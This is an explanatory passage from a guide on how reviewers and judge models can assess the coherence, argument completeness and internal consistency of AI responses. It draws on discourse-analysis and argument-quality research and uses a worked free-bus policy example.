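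- In linear progression, the rheme of one sentence supplies the theme of the next. "The city has cut its bus fares. The lower fares have attracted new passengers. Most of these passengers used to walk."
- With a constant theme, every sentence is about the same thing. "The 14 bus runs from the station to the hospital. It leaves every ten minutes. It also stops at the university."
- With derived themes, each sentence takes up one part of a larger topic. "The city's buses are busy at different times. The school routes fill up before nine. The hospital routes are busiest when the shifts change."

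Linear progression suits an explanation of causes, and derived themes suit a comparison of options. A response can use all three patterns, and reviewers should not prefer one for its own sake. They only need to notice when a sentence's starting point fits none of them.

### Checking how a response introduces its concepts

Zhao and colleagues divide concept introduction into two checks. The first is whether the opening gives the reader the necessary background, context or motivation before the main claim. The second is whether the body briefly explains new concepts, models and terms. Reviewers compare the openings first, and compare the bodies only if both openings are reasonable.

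One of their deliberately altered reports shows what a failure looks like. The original began with the forces changing the financial industry, such as new technology and regulation. The altered version opened with the claim that "RegTech, tokenization, and embedded finance" were redefining the sector, and moved some of the background to a later paragraph. Both versions contained most of the same material, but the altered one introduced these terms before anything that would help a reader understand them.

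A reviewer can carry out both checks as follows:

1. Describe the reader in one line, including what the query shows they already know.
2. Read the opening and ask whether that reader would understand the main claim when it arrives.
3. In the rest of the response, mark each new term, name, figure or assumption where it first appears.
4. For each mark, find what prepared the reader. It could be the query, an earlier sentence, an explanation on the spot or ordinary knowledge.
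5. If nothing did, ask whether the reader could still tell what the sentence means. Count the gap only if they could not.

Here are the most important marks for the free-bus pair:

| Response | New item | What prepares the reader | Does a gap block understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "free" | A definition in the same sentence | No |
| A | "ridership" | An explanation in brackets | No |
| A | "congestion" | Only ordinary knowledge of traffic | No |
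| A | "the 20% … that fares now provide" | An earlier sentence, which gives 8% | Yes, because the reader can't tell which share to assume |
| B | "the aim" | The mention of "different reasons" just before | No |
| B | "congestion" | An easy inference that less traffic is one of those reasons | No |
| B | "surveys from three cities" | The response introduces them as new and says what they cover | No |

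Both openings are reasonable. Response B's is better on a strict reading of Zhao and colleagues' definition because it begins with background. But the query also provides background, so someone who has just asked whether the city should make its buses free needs no preparation for "Yes, the city should make its buses free".

The only gap in the body that blocks understanding is the 20% figure. It is a contradiction, so the reviewer should record it under internal consistency and leave it out of this count. The two responses are then equal on concept introduction.

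Response A should not win just because it defines more terms. Response B doesn't need to define "farebox recovery" because it says in ordinary words that fares cover a small share of the cost of running the buses. If reviewers gave credit for every definition, they would favour responses that introduce jargon and then explain it over responses that use plain words from the start.

Reviewers also need to use judgement when they compare the total number of unexplained terms. A long report introduces more terms than a short one, so it has more chances to leave one unexplained. One unexplained term in the main recommendation can matter more than four in a side remark, so reviewers should compare what the missing explanations prevent the reader from understanding.

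### Cohesion and local coherence

Halliday and Hasan's *Cohesion in English* (1976) groups the visible links that make up cohesion into five kinds:

- reference, such as "it" for a bus already mentioned;
- substitution, such as "the red one";
- ellipsis, where the writer omits words that the reader can recover;
- conjunction, such as "therefore";
- lexical cohesion, such as repeated or related words.

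The following invented passage has plenty of them:

> The city runs eighty buses. Therefore, buses are a popular topic. However, popular topics change quickly. As a result, the council meets on Tuesdays. Moreover, Tuesday is a quiet day on the roads.

Most of the sentences repeat words from the one before, and four of the five begin with a connective, but the passage doesn't develop a point. "As a result" implies that the council meets on Tuesdays because popular topics change quickly, which makes no sense.

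Sentences can also cohere without connectives or repeated words. In "The last 14 bus has gone. We'll have to walk", readers use what they know about buses to infer that the first sentence gives the reason for the second.

In *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (1982), Carrell criticised the idea that links in a text make it coherent. Readers use their knowledge of the world to connect sentences, and often notice a link between two words only because they have already understood how the sentences fit together. For example, readers see "bus" and "fuel" as related in "The bus stopped halfway up the hill. Nobody had checked the fuel" because they know that buses can run out of fuel.

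Connectives such as "because" and "although" are still useful despite Carrell's criticism, since they can save the reader from guessing which relation the writer meant. A reviewer can test a connective by covering it, deciding how the two sentences are related, and then checking whether the connective expresses that relation.

Reviewers would learn very little about current models by counting links. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues examined thousands of explanations by six models from around 2024 and found that poor explanations were mainly too wordy and rarely lacked cohesion. Zhao and colleagues found that the reports that often lost comparisons tended to read smoothly despite weak underlying connections.

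### Resigning to take a PhD place

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this failure with a report about whether to quit a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. One paragraph covers financial risks, such as living costs, international travel and the loss of a salary, and includes advice to draw up a detailed budget. The next begins "From a career development perspective" and describes benefits, including good training, academic networks and higher starting salaries.

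The transition sounds natural, and the order follows one of Daneš's patterns, since risks and career prospects are both parts of the larger topic of resigning. But the reader doesn't learn how the first paragraph affects the second. The list of benefits would be the same for someone with no savings as for someone with two years' salary saved.

Zhao and colleagues say the missing piece is a decision rule. They suggest adding a sentence that turns the risks into a condition, then beginning the next paragraph by saying that the long-term benefits matter most only if that condition holds, so that the second paragraph uses the result of the first. For example, the report could say, "If your savings would cover six months of unexpected costs, the financial risk is manageable. In that case, the decision depends mainly on your career plans."

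A writer may list the considerations first and weigh them later, so reviewers should look ahead before they record a serious fault. If a later paragraph combines the risks and the benefits, the transition needs at most a short signpost. If none does, the user asked how to think about a decision and got only a checklist.

Local coherence concerns the step from one paragraph to the next. Global coherence may still be sound in this case, because both paragraphs serve a purpose in the report. A missing warrant is a different problem, which would arise if the report claimed that a Princeton degree raises salaries without saying why.

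The same distinction applies to the free-bus pair. After the report that ridership rose by a third in another city, the next sentence in Response A is "Congestion will fall". The reader can't tell whether this is meant as a conclusion from the rise in ridership or as a separate benefit. Adding "so" would mark it as a conclusion and repair the local coherence, but the warrant would still be missing.

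Response B also changes subject, from the budget to congestion. But its key step is well connected, because one sentence says that drivers would have to switch to the bus, and the next reports how few did. A rater could reasonably prefer Response B slightly on local coherence.

### Why these faults are easy to miss

Readers infer the connections between sentences so quickly that they may not notice doing it. A reviewer who knows the subject can supply a missing step from memory and then credit the response with it.

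Judge models may also overlook breaks in local coherence. Zhao and colleagues took 300 queries with their reports, damaged one dimension of a report at a time, and asked judge models to compare the damaged version with the original. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 failed relatively often to penalise damage to local coherence and warrants. The researchers suggest that it filled the gaps with its own inferences.

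LogicJudge, a judge model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task, also had more trouble with local coherence. They explain that such faults seldom show up in a single, clearly wrong sentence. A condition may gradually change, or a claim may become broader, as when "most new passengers used to walk" turns into "most passengers used to walk" two sentences later. A reader has to compare the sentences to notice the change. This may also be why their human reviewers agreed less on local coherence than on concept introduction (a kappa of 0.68 against 0.76 with pair-specific criteria).

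When reviewers hesitate between two sentences, they can write down the link they inferred. If the link uses only what the response has said and what the reader knows, the connection is sound. If the reviewer had to add a claim that the reader might dispute, the response should have included it.

### Conclusions first, and background that delays them

Given-new order is usually compatible with the common advice to begin with the answer, because the user's question supplies the given information and the answer supplies the new.

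The exception is an answer that depends on something the user doesn't know. An official who has never heard of farebox recovery can't use "Yes, provided that farebox recovery stays below 10%." The response can still begin with the answer and explain the term in the same sentence: "Yes, provided that fares cover less than 10% of the cost of running the buses."

Background can also delay an answer without helping the reader understand it. Suppose a response to the free-bus query opens with three paragraphs on the history of the city's buses. If the reviewer judges that the user would understand the answer just as well without them, they earn no credit for concept introduction. Their irrelevance counts against global coherence, and if they make the verdict hard to find, that counts against task alignment.

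Zhao and colleagues' rule favours openings that set up the background, so a reviewer could easily reward the longer introduction. The rubric should count background only if the reader needs it to understand what follows.

### Naming the reader

Whether a gap blocks understanding depends on the reader. In an example from Clark and Haviland, a speaker mentions a full moon on March 15 and then adds, "This time it was Maxine that Max killed." Most people would find the connection baffling, but someone who knows that Max is a werewolf and that werewolves kill at every full moon would follow it easily.

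Experts can follow many steps that a beginner needs to see, and they may even learn more when some links are left out. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara and colleagues gave school students one of four versions of a science text, which varied in how clearly they connected neighbouring sentences and the text as a whole. Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the more coherent text. Students who knew more gained a deeper understanding from the least coherent version, as measured by tasks such as solving problems and drawing inferences. The researchers' explanation was that the gaps made these students use what they knew.

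O'Reilly and McNamara later narrowed this finding in *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2007). The less cohesive text helped only knowledgeable readers with weaker reading skills. Skilled, knowledgeable readers did better with the more cohesive text.

Both studies measured how much people learned from a text, whereas a city official who asks about free buses wants a recommendation they can check. Neither study is therefore a reason to reward gaps in a model's response. The studies do show that the same text can be better for one reader and worse for another, so two reviewers with different readers in mind could disagree without either making a mistake.

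A rubric should therefore specify the intended reader of the responses. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues require evaluators to settle the task, the audience and the writer's goal before they judge an explanation. Their audience was researchers in language technology. For the free-bus query, the rubric could define the reader as "a city official who knows the local buses but has no training in transport economics." Reviewers would then accept "fares" and "budget" without explanation but expect "farebox recovery" to be explained.

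This matters most when the reviewers' knowledge differs from the reader's. If the reader is a transport official, a reviewer with a philosophy degree may be confused by a term that every transport official uses, and a transport economist may not notice that a term is new to the official. A short list of terms the reader knows would help both reviewers.

If users don't say who they are, the wording of the query is often the best evidence of what they already know. A user who asks how free buses would affect farebox recovery almost certainly knows what that term means.

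## Argument completeness

A response can answer the question, stay organised and be easy to follow, and still give no good reason to accept its conclusion. The last three dimensions used by Zhao and colleagues (evidence, warrants, and qualifiers and counterpoints) cover this problem by together measuring how complete an argument is.

### Toulmin's six parts

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958):

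- the claim is the conclusion the writer wants the reader to accept;
- the grounds are the evidence for it;
- the warrant is the reason why this evidence supports the claim;
- the backing is support for the warrant itself;
- the qualifier says how strongly the claim holds, as "probably" does;
- the rebuttal names circumstances in which the claim would not hold.

Toulmin uses "rebuttal" to mean an exception to the writer's own claim, rather than the everyday sense of a reply to an opponent. Rubrics rarely need to separate such exceptions from words like "probably", so both can be called "qualifiers".

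A response usually contains several arguments, and reviewers should label them one at a time. Here are the parts of the congestion argument in each free-bus response:

| Part | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Congestion will fall | Traffic would change little |
| Grounds | Ridership rose by a third in one similar city | In three cities, about one in ten new passengers had driven |
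| Warrant | Missing | Congestion falls only if drivers switch to the bus |
| Backing | None | None, but few readers would ask for it |
| Qualifier | None | None in the claim itself |
| Rebuttal | None | A local survey might find many drivers ready to switch |

The claim about traffic in Response B then becomes the grounds for its verdict that the city should keep its fares. That step also needs a warrant, namely that cutting traffic is the main reason to drop fares. The response does not include this warrant explicitly, but according to its last sentence, a different aim would change the answer.

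### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

An argument can have all six parts and still be terrible:

> Free buses will probably clear the roads. The driver of the 14 bus saw less traffic last Tuesday, and what one driver sees in a day is true of the whole city, because drivers know the roads. The only exception would be if Tuesday was a public holiday.

Reviewers therefore also need to test whether the parts are any good. Deductive validity, which requires that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, is too strict for most everyday arguments. Reviewers could instead check for common fallacies, and *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2017) mentions a list of 61 types. But an argument that avoids every fallacy on a list may still be bad, because nobody knows whether the list is complete.

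Stab and Gurevych prefer a test by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, which sets three conditions for a good argument. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, define them as follows:

- a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of being believed;
- a premise is relevant if it helps the reader accept or reject the conclusion;
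- the premises are sufficient if, together, they make it rational to draw the conclusion.

An argument that meets all three conditions is cogent. Reviewers check acceptability and relevance for each premise separately, but sufficiency for all the premises together. An argument can therefore include an irrelevant premise and still be sufficient, if the other premises are enough to support the conclusion.

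In Response A, the rise in ridership is believable and somewhat relevant to congestion, but not sufficient. The test does not show what would repair the argument. A sentence on how the new passengers used to travel might help, but evidence of fuller buses in ten more cities would not. Dividing the argument into Toulmin's parts shows that it is missing the warrant rather than more grounds.

Acceptability overlaps with factual correctness. Johnson and Blair define acceptability by what the reader has good reason to believe, because people often cannot establish what is true. Zhao and colleagues kept relevance and sufficiency in their rubric but left out acceptability, so a reviewer who doubts a premise should record the doubt with the factual errors.

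### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Wachsmuth and colleagues combined these conditions with older ideas about persuasion and debate. Their taxonomy has three branches, each with one main quality:

| Branch | Main quality | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency: the premises justify the conclusion | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness: the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and a good order |
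| Dialectical | Reasonableness: the argument helps to settle the issue | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, and answers to likely objections |

With an overall score, this makes 15 qualities in total: one overall, three main and eleven finer ones.

The dialectical branch covers a fault that a check of premises can miss. Suppose Response A added good evidence that the new passengers would otherwise have driven. Its argument about congestion would be much stronger, but the response would still ignore the obvious worry that the buses might not have room for a third more passengers.

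A rubric for logical quality needs only cogency and answers to objections from this taxonomy. Clarity and order belong to other dimensions or to style, and credibility and emotional appeal can make an argument more persuasive without improving its reasoning.

A rubric that requires responses to answer objections needs a limit, because people can always think of another objection. Wachsmuth and colleagues adopt one from the logician T. Edward Damer, who expects writers to answer only the objections they can anticipate. A requirement to state warrants needs a similar limit.

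### Why nobody can state every step

People often leave out parts of their arguments. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote an argument whose premises are that everyone, even a murderer, has a right to life and that executing someone violates this right. Its conclusion, that the death penalty is wrong, is unstated, but any reader would infer it.

A strict reviewer might still want every step in writing. The writer and logician Lewis Carroll showed why this is impossible in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), a short comic dialogue. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

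- (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other;
- (B) two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to conclude Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles proposes premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and asks again, so Achilles needs premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one so far, with several million to come.

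Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017). On one common reading, a rule for drawing conclusions is different from a premise, so adding the rule to the premises doesn't draw the conclusion, and at some point the reader has to draw it.

This does not excuse Response A. The Tortoise learns nothing new about triangles from premise C, but "the new passengers would otherwise have driven" is a claim about people in a particular city, and it could easily be false.

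### A stopping rule

A written warrant lets the reader check the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Stating it adds very little if the reader would accept the step anyway, but if they could reasonably reject it, omitting the warrant keeps them from examining a claim the conclusion depends on. This suggests that a missing warrant should count as a gap only if the intended reader could reasonably dispute it.

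A reviewer can apply the rule by trying to describe a plausible situation in which the evidence is true and the conclusion is false. The Tortoise can't describe one, because no triangle satisfies A and B but not Z. A reviewer of Response A can do it in a few seconds, because the new passengers might have walked before.

Here are the main steps in the free-bus pair:

| Step | Unstated warrant | How it could fail | Result |
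|---|---|---|---|
| Both: fares are a small share of the budget, so the city can do without them | The city can find the money elsewhere | The city is already cutting routes to save money | A gap, but both responses have it |
| A: ridership rose, so congestion will fall | The new passengers would otherwise have driven | They used to walk | A gap |
| B: few new passengers elsewhere had driven, so traffic here would change little | Drivers here would behave like drivers there | Parking here is unusually expensive | A small gap, because the response says a local survey could change its answer |

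Response B is clearly better on warrants. The gap in the budget argument does not affect the comparison, since neither response fills it.

Some warrants are harder to judge. Suppose a third response says that drivers would switch to the bus and congestion would therefore fall. A city official might accept this, while a transport economist would object that emptier roads attract new drivers. The gap should count if the official would take the objection seriously on hearing it. Otherwise, a response could score higher just because its readers don't know of the objection.

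The test also works poorly for long calculations. If a response skips ten lines of algebra, there may be no situation in which the premises are true and the result is false, but the reader can't see that. The reviewer should then ask whether the reader could fill in the missing lines.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which objections are reasonable. If each reviewer writes down the objection they have in mind, an adjudicator can at least see what the disagreement is about.

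### The market for cell-lysis devices

Zhao and colleagues give a realistic example of missing warrants. A user asked for a report on the global and Chinese markets for cell lysis machines, which laboratories use to break cells open and get at their contents, such as DNA or proteins. The response explained the market's growth by listing causes, including the expansion of the biomedical industry, government policy and better technology.

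The report sounds like professional analysis, but it doesn't explain how any of these causes leads a laboratory to buy a machine. Zhao and colleagues suggest spelling out at least one complete chain:

1. The biomedical industry expands.
2. Laboratories process more samples.
3. They need to break open more cells.
4. Their existing machines can't keep up.
5. They buy more machines.

The stopping rule is less demanding. An investor who reads the report would probably accept that a growing industry processes more samples, and that more samples mean more cells to break open, but they could dispute the step to the fourth link. Laboratories might have idle machines, run their machines longer each day, or break cells open with chemicals instead. One sentence showing that existing machines are at full capacity would strengthen the argument more than careful statements of the earlier steps.

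The claim about technology has a larger gap, because better technology could also reduce sales. If a new machine does the work of two old ones, a laboratory may need fewer machines. The response would have to say whether the improvements make the machines cheaper, faster or useful for new purposes, and why that leads to more purchases.

An argument that cites government policy also needs to explain how the policy has its effect. Zhao and colleagues mention research grants that increase equipment budgets and new standards that encourage laboratories to automate. An investor who reads only that "policy creates a favourable environment" does not know which policy to look up.

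### Real qualifiers and empty hedges

A reader can learn from a real qualifier how far to rely on a conclusion, or what would change it. Response B's last sentence is a real qualifier because the official could commission the local survey it mentions. "Results may vary, and policymakers should consider many factors" does not help the official decide anything. A reviewer can test a qualifier by imagining it in a response to an unrelated question. If it fits equally well there, it is probably an empty hedge.

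Zhao and colleagues tested judge models on reports they had altered to sound either less or more cautious. In one report on finance, they removed real qualifiers. The original described a new kind of market infrastructure as a "potential" result and listed unsolved problems with scale, regulation and energy use. The altered version called the result "inevitable" and said that only minor adjustments were likely to be needed. In other reports, they made the wording more cautious without adding any new conditions. Of the five superficial changes they tested, this added caution was the least effective at making judge models prefer the altered report.

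Qualifiers also affect how much evidence an argument needs. Stab and Gurevych discuss a student's claim that watching too much television "can" harm communication skills. One good example is enough to support "can", but raters often overlooked the word and marked the argument as insufficient. Similarly, "congestion could fall" needs much less support than "congestion will fall".

A response could take advantage of this by weakening every claim until almost no evidence is needed. The reviewer should then check task alignment, because the official already knows that free buses could reduce congestion and wants to know whether they probably would.

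### Does completeness only reward length?

Warrants, qualifiers and answers to objections all add length, so a test of completeness might just favour the longer response. There is some evidence for this. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained software to predict the scores, from 1 to 3, that experts had given 304 short arguments from debate websites. For overall quality, always guessing the average score gave an average error of 0.45 points. Using every available feature of the text reduced the error to 0.37, and using only measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences, worked just as well, with an error of 0.36. Wachsmuth and Werner say this casts doubt on the validity of the scores.

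Another possible explanation for the result is that the longer arguments really were better. They came from a collection that only included texts of 10 to 110 words, and a ten-word argument has hardly any room for a reason. Among reports of several thousand words, the longer ones may not be better.

Stab and Gurevych found more direct signs of a bias. One of their three raters marked far fewer arguments as insufficient than the other two, and the arguments the raters disagreed on tended to have many premises. Several weak premises can look like enough evidence when raters don't check what each one adds.

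The stopping rule gives some protection, because reviewers look for disputable gaps and give no credit for extra parts. A response that carefully explains why fewer cars mean less traffic gains nothing, since the official would have accepted that anyway. A longer response also makes more claims, and each may add a new gap. One sentence, such as "Most of the new passengers had previously driven", could fix Response A's main gap if there were evidence for it.

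### How reliably people judge completeness

Many of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters disagree half as much as expected by chance, alpha is 0.5. On a scale such as 1 to 3, alpha can be calculated so that a disagreement between 1 and 3 counts more than one between 1 and 2.

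Stab and Gurevych asked only about sufficiency. After discussing 20 practice paragraphs together, three raters read 433 paragraphs from student essays and decided, yes or no, whether the premises gave enough evidence for the claim. Alpha was 0.77, which is high for a judgement about reasoning. Some disagreements came from vague words. For example, raters differed on whether a few examples could show that cities offer "many" opportunities.

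Wachsmuth and colleagues found much lower agreement when three experts scored the 304 debate arguments on all 15 qualities. Alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, counting only the two experts who agreed most on each quality. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reports alpha for all three experts as 0.38 for cogency, 0.27 for the sufficiency of the premises and 0.17 for answers to objections.

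Several differences could explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.27 for sufficiency. Stab and Gurevych's raters answered one yes-or-no question about fairly orderly essays, while the experts gave 15 scores to each of the often chaotic debate posts. A further problem with rating answers to objections was that hardly any posts contained them. The majority of the experts gave 231 of the 304 arguments the lowest score for this quality, and only one the highest.

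Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, tried to make the task easier by cutting the 15 scores to four: cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. The eleven finer qualities became questions for raters to think about without answering, such as "Do the justifications provide enough support to draw a conclusion?" On 200 of the debate arguments, online workers who used this design agreed more closely with the experts' cogency scores (an alpha of 0.46) than workers in an earlier study that used all 15 scores (0.27).

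The team then used the design to build GAQCorpus, which contains 5,285 arguments from three kinds of website. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) compared the average scores of trained linguists with those of online workers. Their agreement on cogency, measured by alpha, was 0.42 on a question-and-answer site, 0.32 on restaurant reviews and only 0.14 on debate forums. A simpler form therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on every kind of text.

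Irony was one cause of disagreement between raters. In a trial, three linguists scored the effectiveness of a post that seemed to defend censorship by arguing that free speech might allow people to challenge "Our Leader". They gave it 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. Raters who disagree about what a writer is claiming can't be expected to agree on how well the writer supports it, so it helps if raters write down the claim before they score the argument.

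| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stab and Gurevych | Whether one paragraph has sufficient premises | Alpha 0.77 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, three experts | Cogency of one argument | Alpha 0.38 |
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, three experts | Sufficiency of one argument's premises | Alpha 0.27 |
| Lauscher and colleagues, linguists and online workers | Cogency of one argument | Alpha 0.14 to 0.42 |
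| Zhao and colleagues, pair-specific criteria | Which of two reports has better evidence | Kappa 0.78 |
| Zhao and colleagues, pair-specific criteria | Which of two reports has better warrants | Kappa 0.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues, pair-specific criteria | Which of two reports has better qualifiers | Kappa 0.74 |

Zhao and colleagues' figures are encouraging because their task is the closest to comparing two responses. Criteria written for each pair raised agreement on evidence and qualifiers, but agreement on warrants was 0.73 with both pair-specific and general criteria. The studies differ too much in their texts, scales and raters to show that comparing pairs raises agreement.

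### Cogent and convincing arguments

A "strong" argument can mean one that persuades its audience or one that should, and people who compare arguments do not always distinguish the two.

*Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) presents the largest early collection of such comparisons, with 16,927 pairs of arguments from two debate websites. For each pair, five online workers each chose the more convincing argument or called the two equal, and explained why in their own words. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same question, so that workers would be less likely to vote for their own opinion.

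One pair was about whether schools should make physical education compulsory. The first argument was that 112,000 people had died so far that year because of a lack of physical activity. The second was that some children, especially those with rich parents, don't understand anything else. Four of the five workers preferred the first argument, and one of them praised its use of statistics. The fifth called the two equal because neither cited any evidence.

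The first argument deserved to win, but it is not cogent. It gives no source for its figure, and it depends on the warrant that compulsory school lessons would make people active enough to prevent such deaths. A reader could easily dispute that warrant, since many of the people who died may have had such lessons as children.

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (2017), checked how closely convincingness follows the qualities in their taxonomy. They took 736 pairs of arguments that had both workers' choices and experts' scores, and calculated how often the argument that workers found more convincing also had the higher score. On their measure, 1 means the more convincing argument always scored higher, and 0 means it scored higher only as often as the other one did.

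| Quality scored by experts | Correlation with convincingness |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.64 |
| Reasonableness | 0.63 |
| Cogency | 0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.44 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.38 |

Convincing arguments thus tend to be cogent, but there are many exceptions. Surprisingly, effectiveness tracked convincingness no better than cogency did, even though it is supposed to measure persuasion. The experts may not have been able to separate the two, since their scores for them were closely correlated (0.81). Either good reasoning does persuade people, or one general impression shaped both scores.

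By far the most common reason workers gave, for 536 of the 736 pairs, was that the winner had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. Because one label covers all of these, nobody can tell how many workers noticed the reasoning and how many only the detail.

The wording of the comparison question can help reviewers judge the argument separately from how convincing it feels. Reviewers asked "Which response is more convincing?" may report how each response affected them, so a question about the argument itself is better, such as "Which response gives the official better reasons to believe its claim about congestion?" A reviewer might find Response A more convincing because it is so direct, and still choose Response B on warrants after trying to write down why fuller buses would mean clearer roads.

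## Consistency, deductive validity and truth

Reviewers who ask whether a response supports its conclusion can easily end up judging whether they believe the conclusion. Four terms help to keep these judgements apart:

- a response is internally consistent if its own numbers, definitions and claims don't contradict each other;
- an argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true;
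- an argument is inductively strong if its premises, when true, make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it;
- a claim is true if it matches the facts.

Imagine a city with twenty bus routes. Eighteen are free, including the 3, and the other two, including the 14, charge $2.

| Argument | Consistent? | Support for the conclusion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route is free, and the 14 is a route, so the 14 is free | Yes | Deductively valid | False |
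| Eighteen of the twenty routes are free, and the 14 is one of the twenty, so the 14 is free | Yes | Inductively strong | False |
| The 3 has red buses, so the 3 is free | Yes | None | True |
| Every route is free, and the 14 is a route that charges $2, so the 14 is free | No | Deductively valid | False |

The first argument fails because it has a false premise. The second has only true premises, but its conclusion is false because the 14 is an exception. The last argument is deductively valid because its premises can never all be true, so they can never all be true while the conclusion is false. A reviewer who checked only validity would miss the contradiction in the premises.

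Consistency alone guarantees very little. "The 3 has red buses, so the 14 is free" is consistent too.

### Which standard a step has to meet

People often ask language models what to do, what will happen or why something happened. For example, they may ask what free buses would do in their city, which evidence from other cities can't guarantee. If reviewers required deductive validity, every forecast about the free buses would fail, and reviewers couldn't tell a careful response from a careless one.

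New information can also weaken an inductive argument, whereas adding a premise never makes a deductively valid argument invalid. If the official learns that the 14 goes to the airport and that airport routes usually charge, the second argument in the table becomes much weaker, although its premises are still true. A reviewer judging inductive strength therefore has to consider what the response left out, as part of judging whether its evidence is sufficient.

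The deductive standard applies to steps that are supposed to follow with certainty, such as calculations, proofs and applications of a rule. "Fares bring in 8% of a $50 million budget, so the city would lose $4 million in fares" is either right or wrong. So is "Everyone over 65 travels free, and you are 70, so you travel free."

A response can contain both deductive and inductive steps, so reviewers should choose the standard for each step separately. Suppose a response says, "Traffic fell in ten similar cities, so it must fall here." The reviewer can replace "must" with "will probably". If the argument is now a good one, the evidence was adequate and the response's mistake was to state its conclusion too strongly.

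### Checking consistency

The consistency dimension used by Zhao and colleagues covers numbers, definitions and positions. A reviewer can check all three in the same way:

1. List every number, definition and position that appears more than once, and every number that is part of a total.
2. Next to each number, write its unit, its date and what it is a share of.
3. Try to describe one situation in which all the entries hold.
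4. If there is no such situation, see whether the response explains the difference, for example by saying that two sources disagree.
5. If it doesn't, note which conclusions depend on the conflicting entries.

The list for Response A to the free-bus query contains two figures for fares, 8% and 20%. Both could be true if one were a share of all spending and the other a share of running costs, but the response describes both as shares of the bus budget. The conflict is serious because the response uses the lower figure to argue that the city can afford the change. With a budget of $50 million, the city would have to replace $4 million at 8% or $10 million at 20%.

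Response B passes the consistency check and is clearly better on this criterion. Its claims that "most" new passengers had walked or cycled and that "about one in ten" had driven are compatible, because the two shares can fit within 100%. Its opening statement that the case depends on the aim is also compatible with its later verdict, which is conditional.

Definitions are harder to check. To test judge models, Zhao and colleagues altered a report that defined "open banking" as a framework for sharing customers' data with other companies. They called this the narrow sense and added that people now use the term for almost any link between financial services, including lending and insurance. A response is at fault when a claim uses one sense of a term and its evidence uses another, as when it defines "free" buses as free for everyone and then cites a city where only residents ride free. Using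 two senses is not a contradiction if the writer keeps them apart.

### Nine social strata

Some contradictions appear only after a calculation. Zhao and colleagues describe a report on the income and wealth of nine social strata in China, which also had to estimate the size of the middle class. It gave these figures:

| Group | Figures in the report | Share of all households |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum 2 | 1%, about 3.2 million households | 1% |
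| Stratum 3 | 10%, about 32 million households | 10% |
| Stratum 4 | 45%, about 144 million households | 45% |
| Stratum 5 | "The lower half of 75%", about 80 million households | 25%, from the number of households |
| Strata 6 to 9 | About 25% | 25% |
| Total without stratum 1 | | 106% |

The report's shares add up to more than 100%, but a quick check would miss this because the percentages it gives for whole groups total only 81%. If 3.2 million households are 1%, there are 320 million in all, so the 80 million in stratum 5 are another 25%. That brings the total to 106% before counting stratum 1's share. Taken literally, "the lower half of 75%" means 37.5%, which would raise the total to 118.5%.

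Each figure could be plausible by itself, and the figures might fit together if some strata overlapped, but the report doesn't say whether they do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the report should state whether the strata overlap, calculate every share from the same base and check that the total is 100%, allowing for rounding. A reviewer should treat the fault as serious, because nobody can work out the size of the middle class from groups whose shares don't add up to 100%.

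### Why readers miss contradictions

Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs with contradictory statements, and many readers didn't notice the contradictions. When these readers later recalled the text, they often left out one or both statements, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch suggest that these readers held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to what they already believed.

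Even readers who are looking for contradictions miss them. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told 94 students that the texts might contain contradictions and asked them to find any. The contradiction was always between the last two sentences. In one text, the second-to-last sentence reported "frequent fluctuations" in which candidates voters preferred. The last sentence either referred to "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it, or introduced the stability as new information by describing a process "thus stabilizing" opinions.

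| Length of text | Missed when worded as given | Missed when worded as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 | 15 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 | 29 of 47 |

In the hardest condition, 24 of the 47 students missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding of the text as 3 or 4 out of 4. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have checked a response properly.

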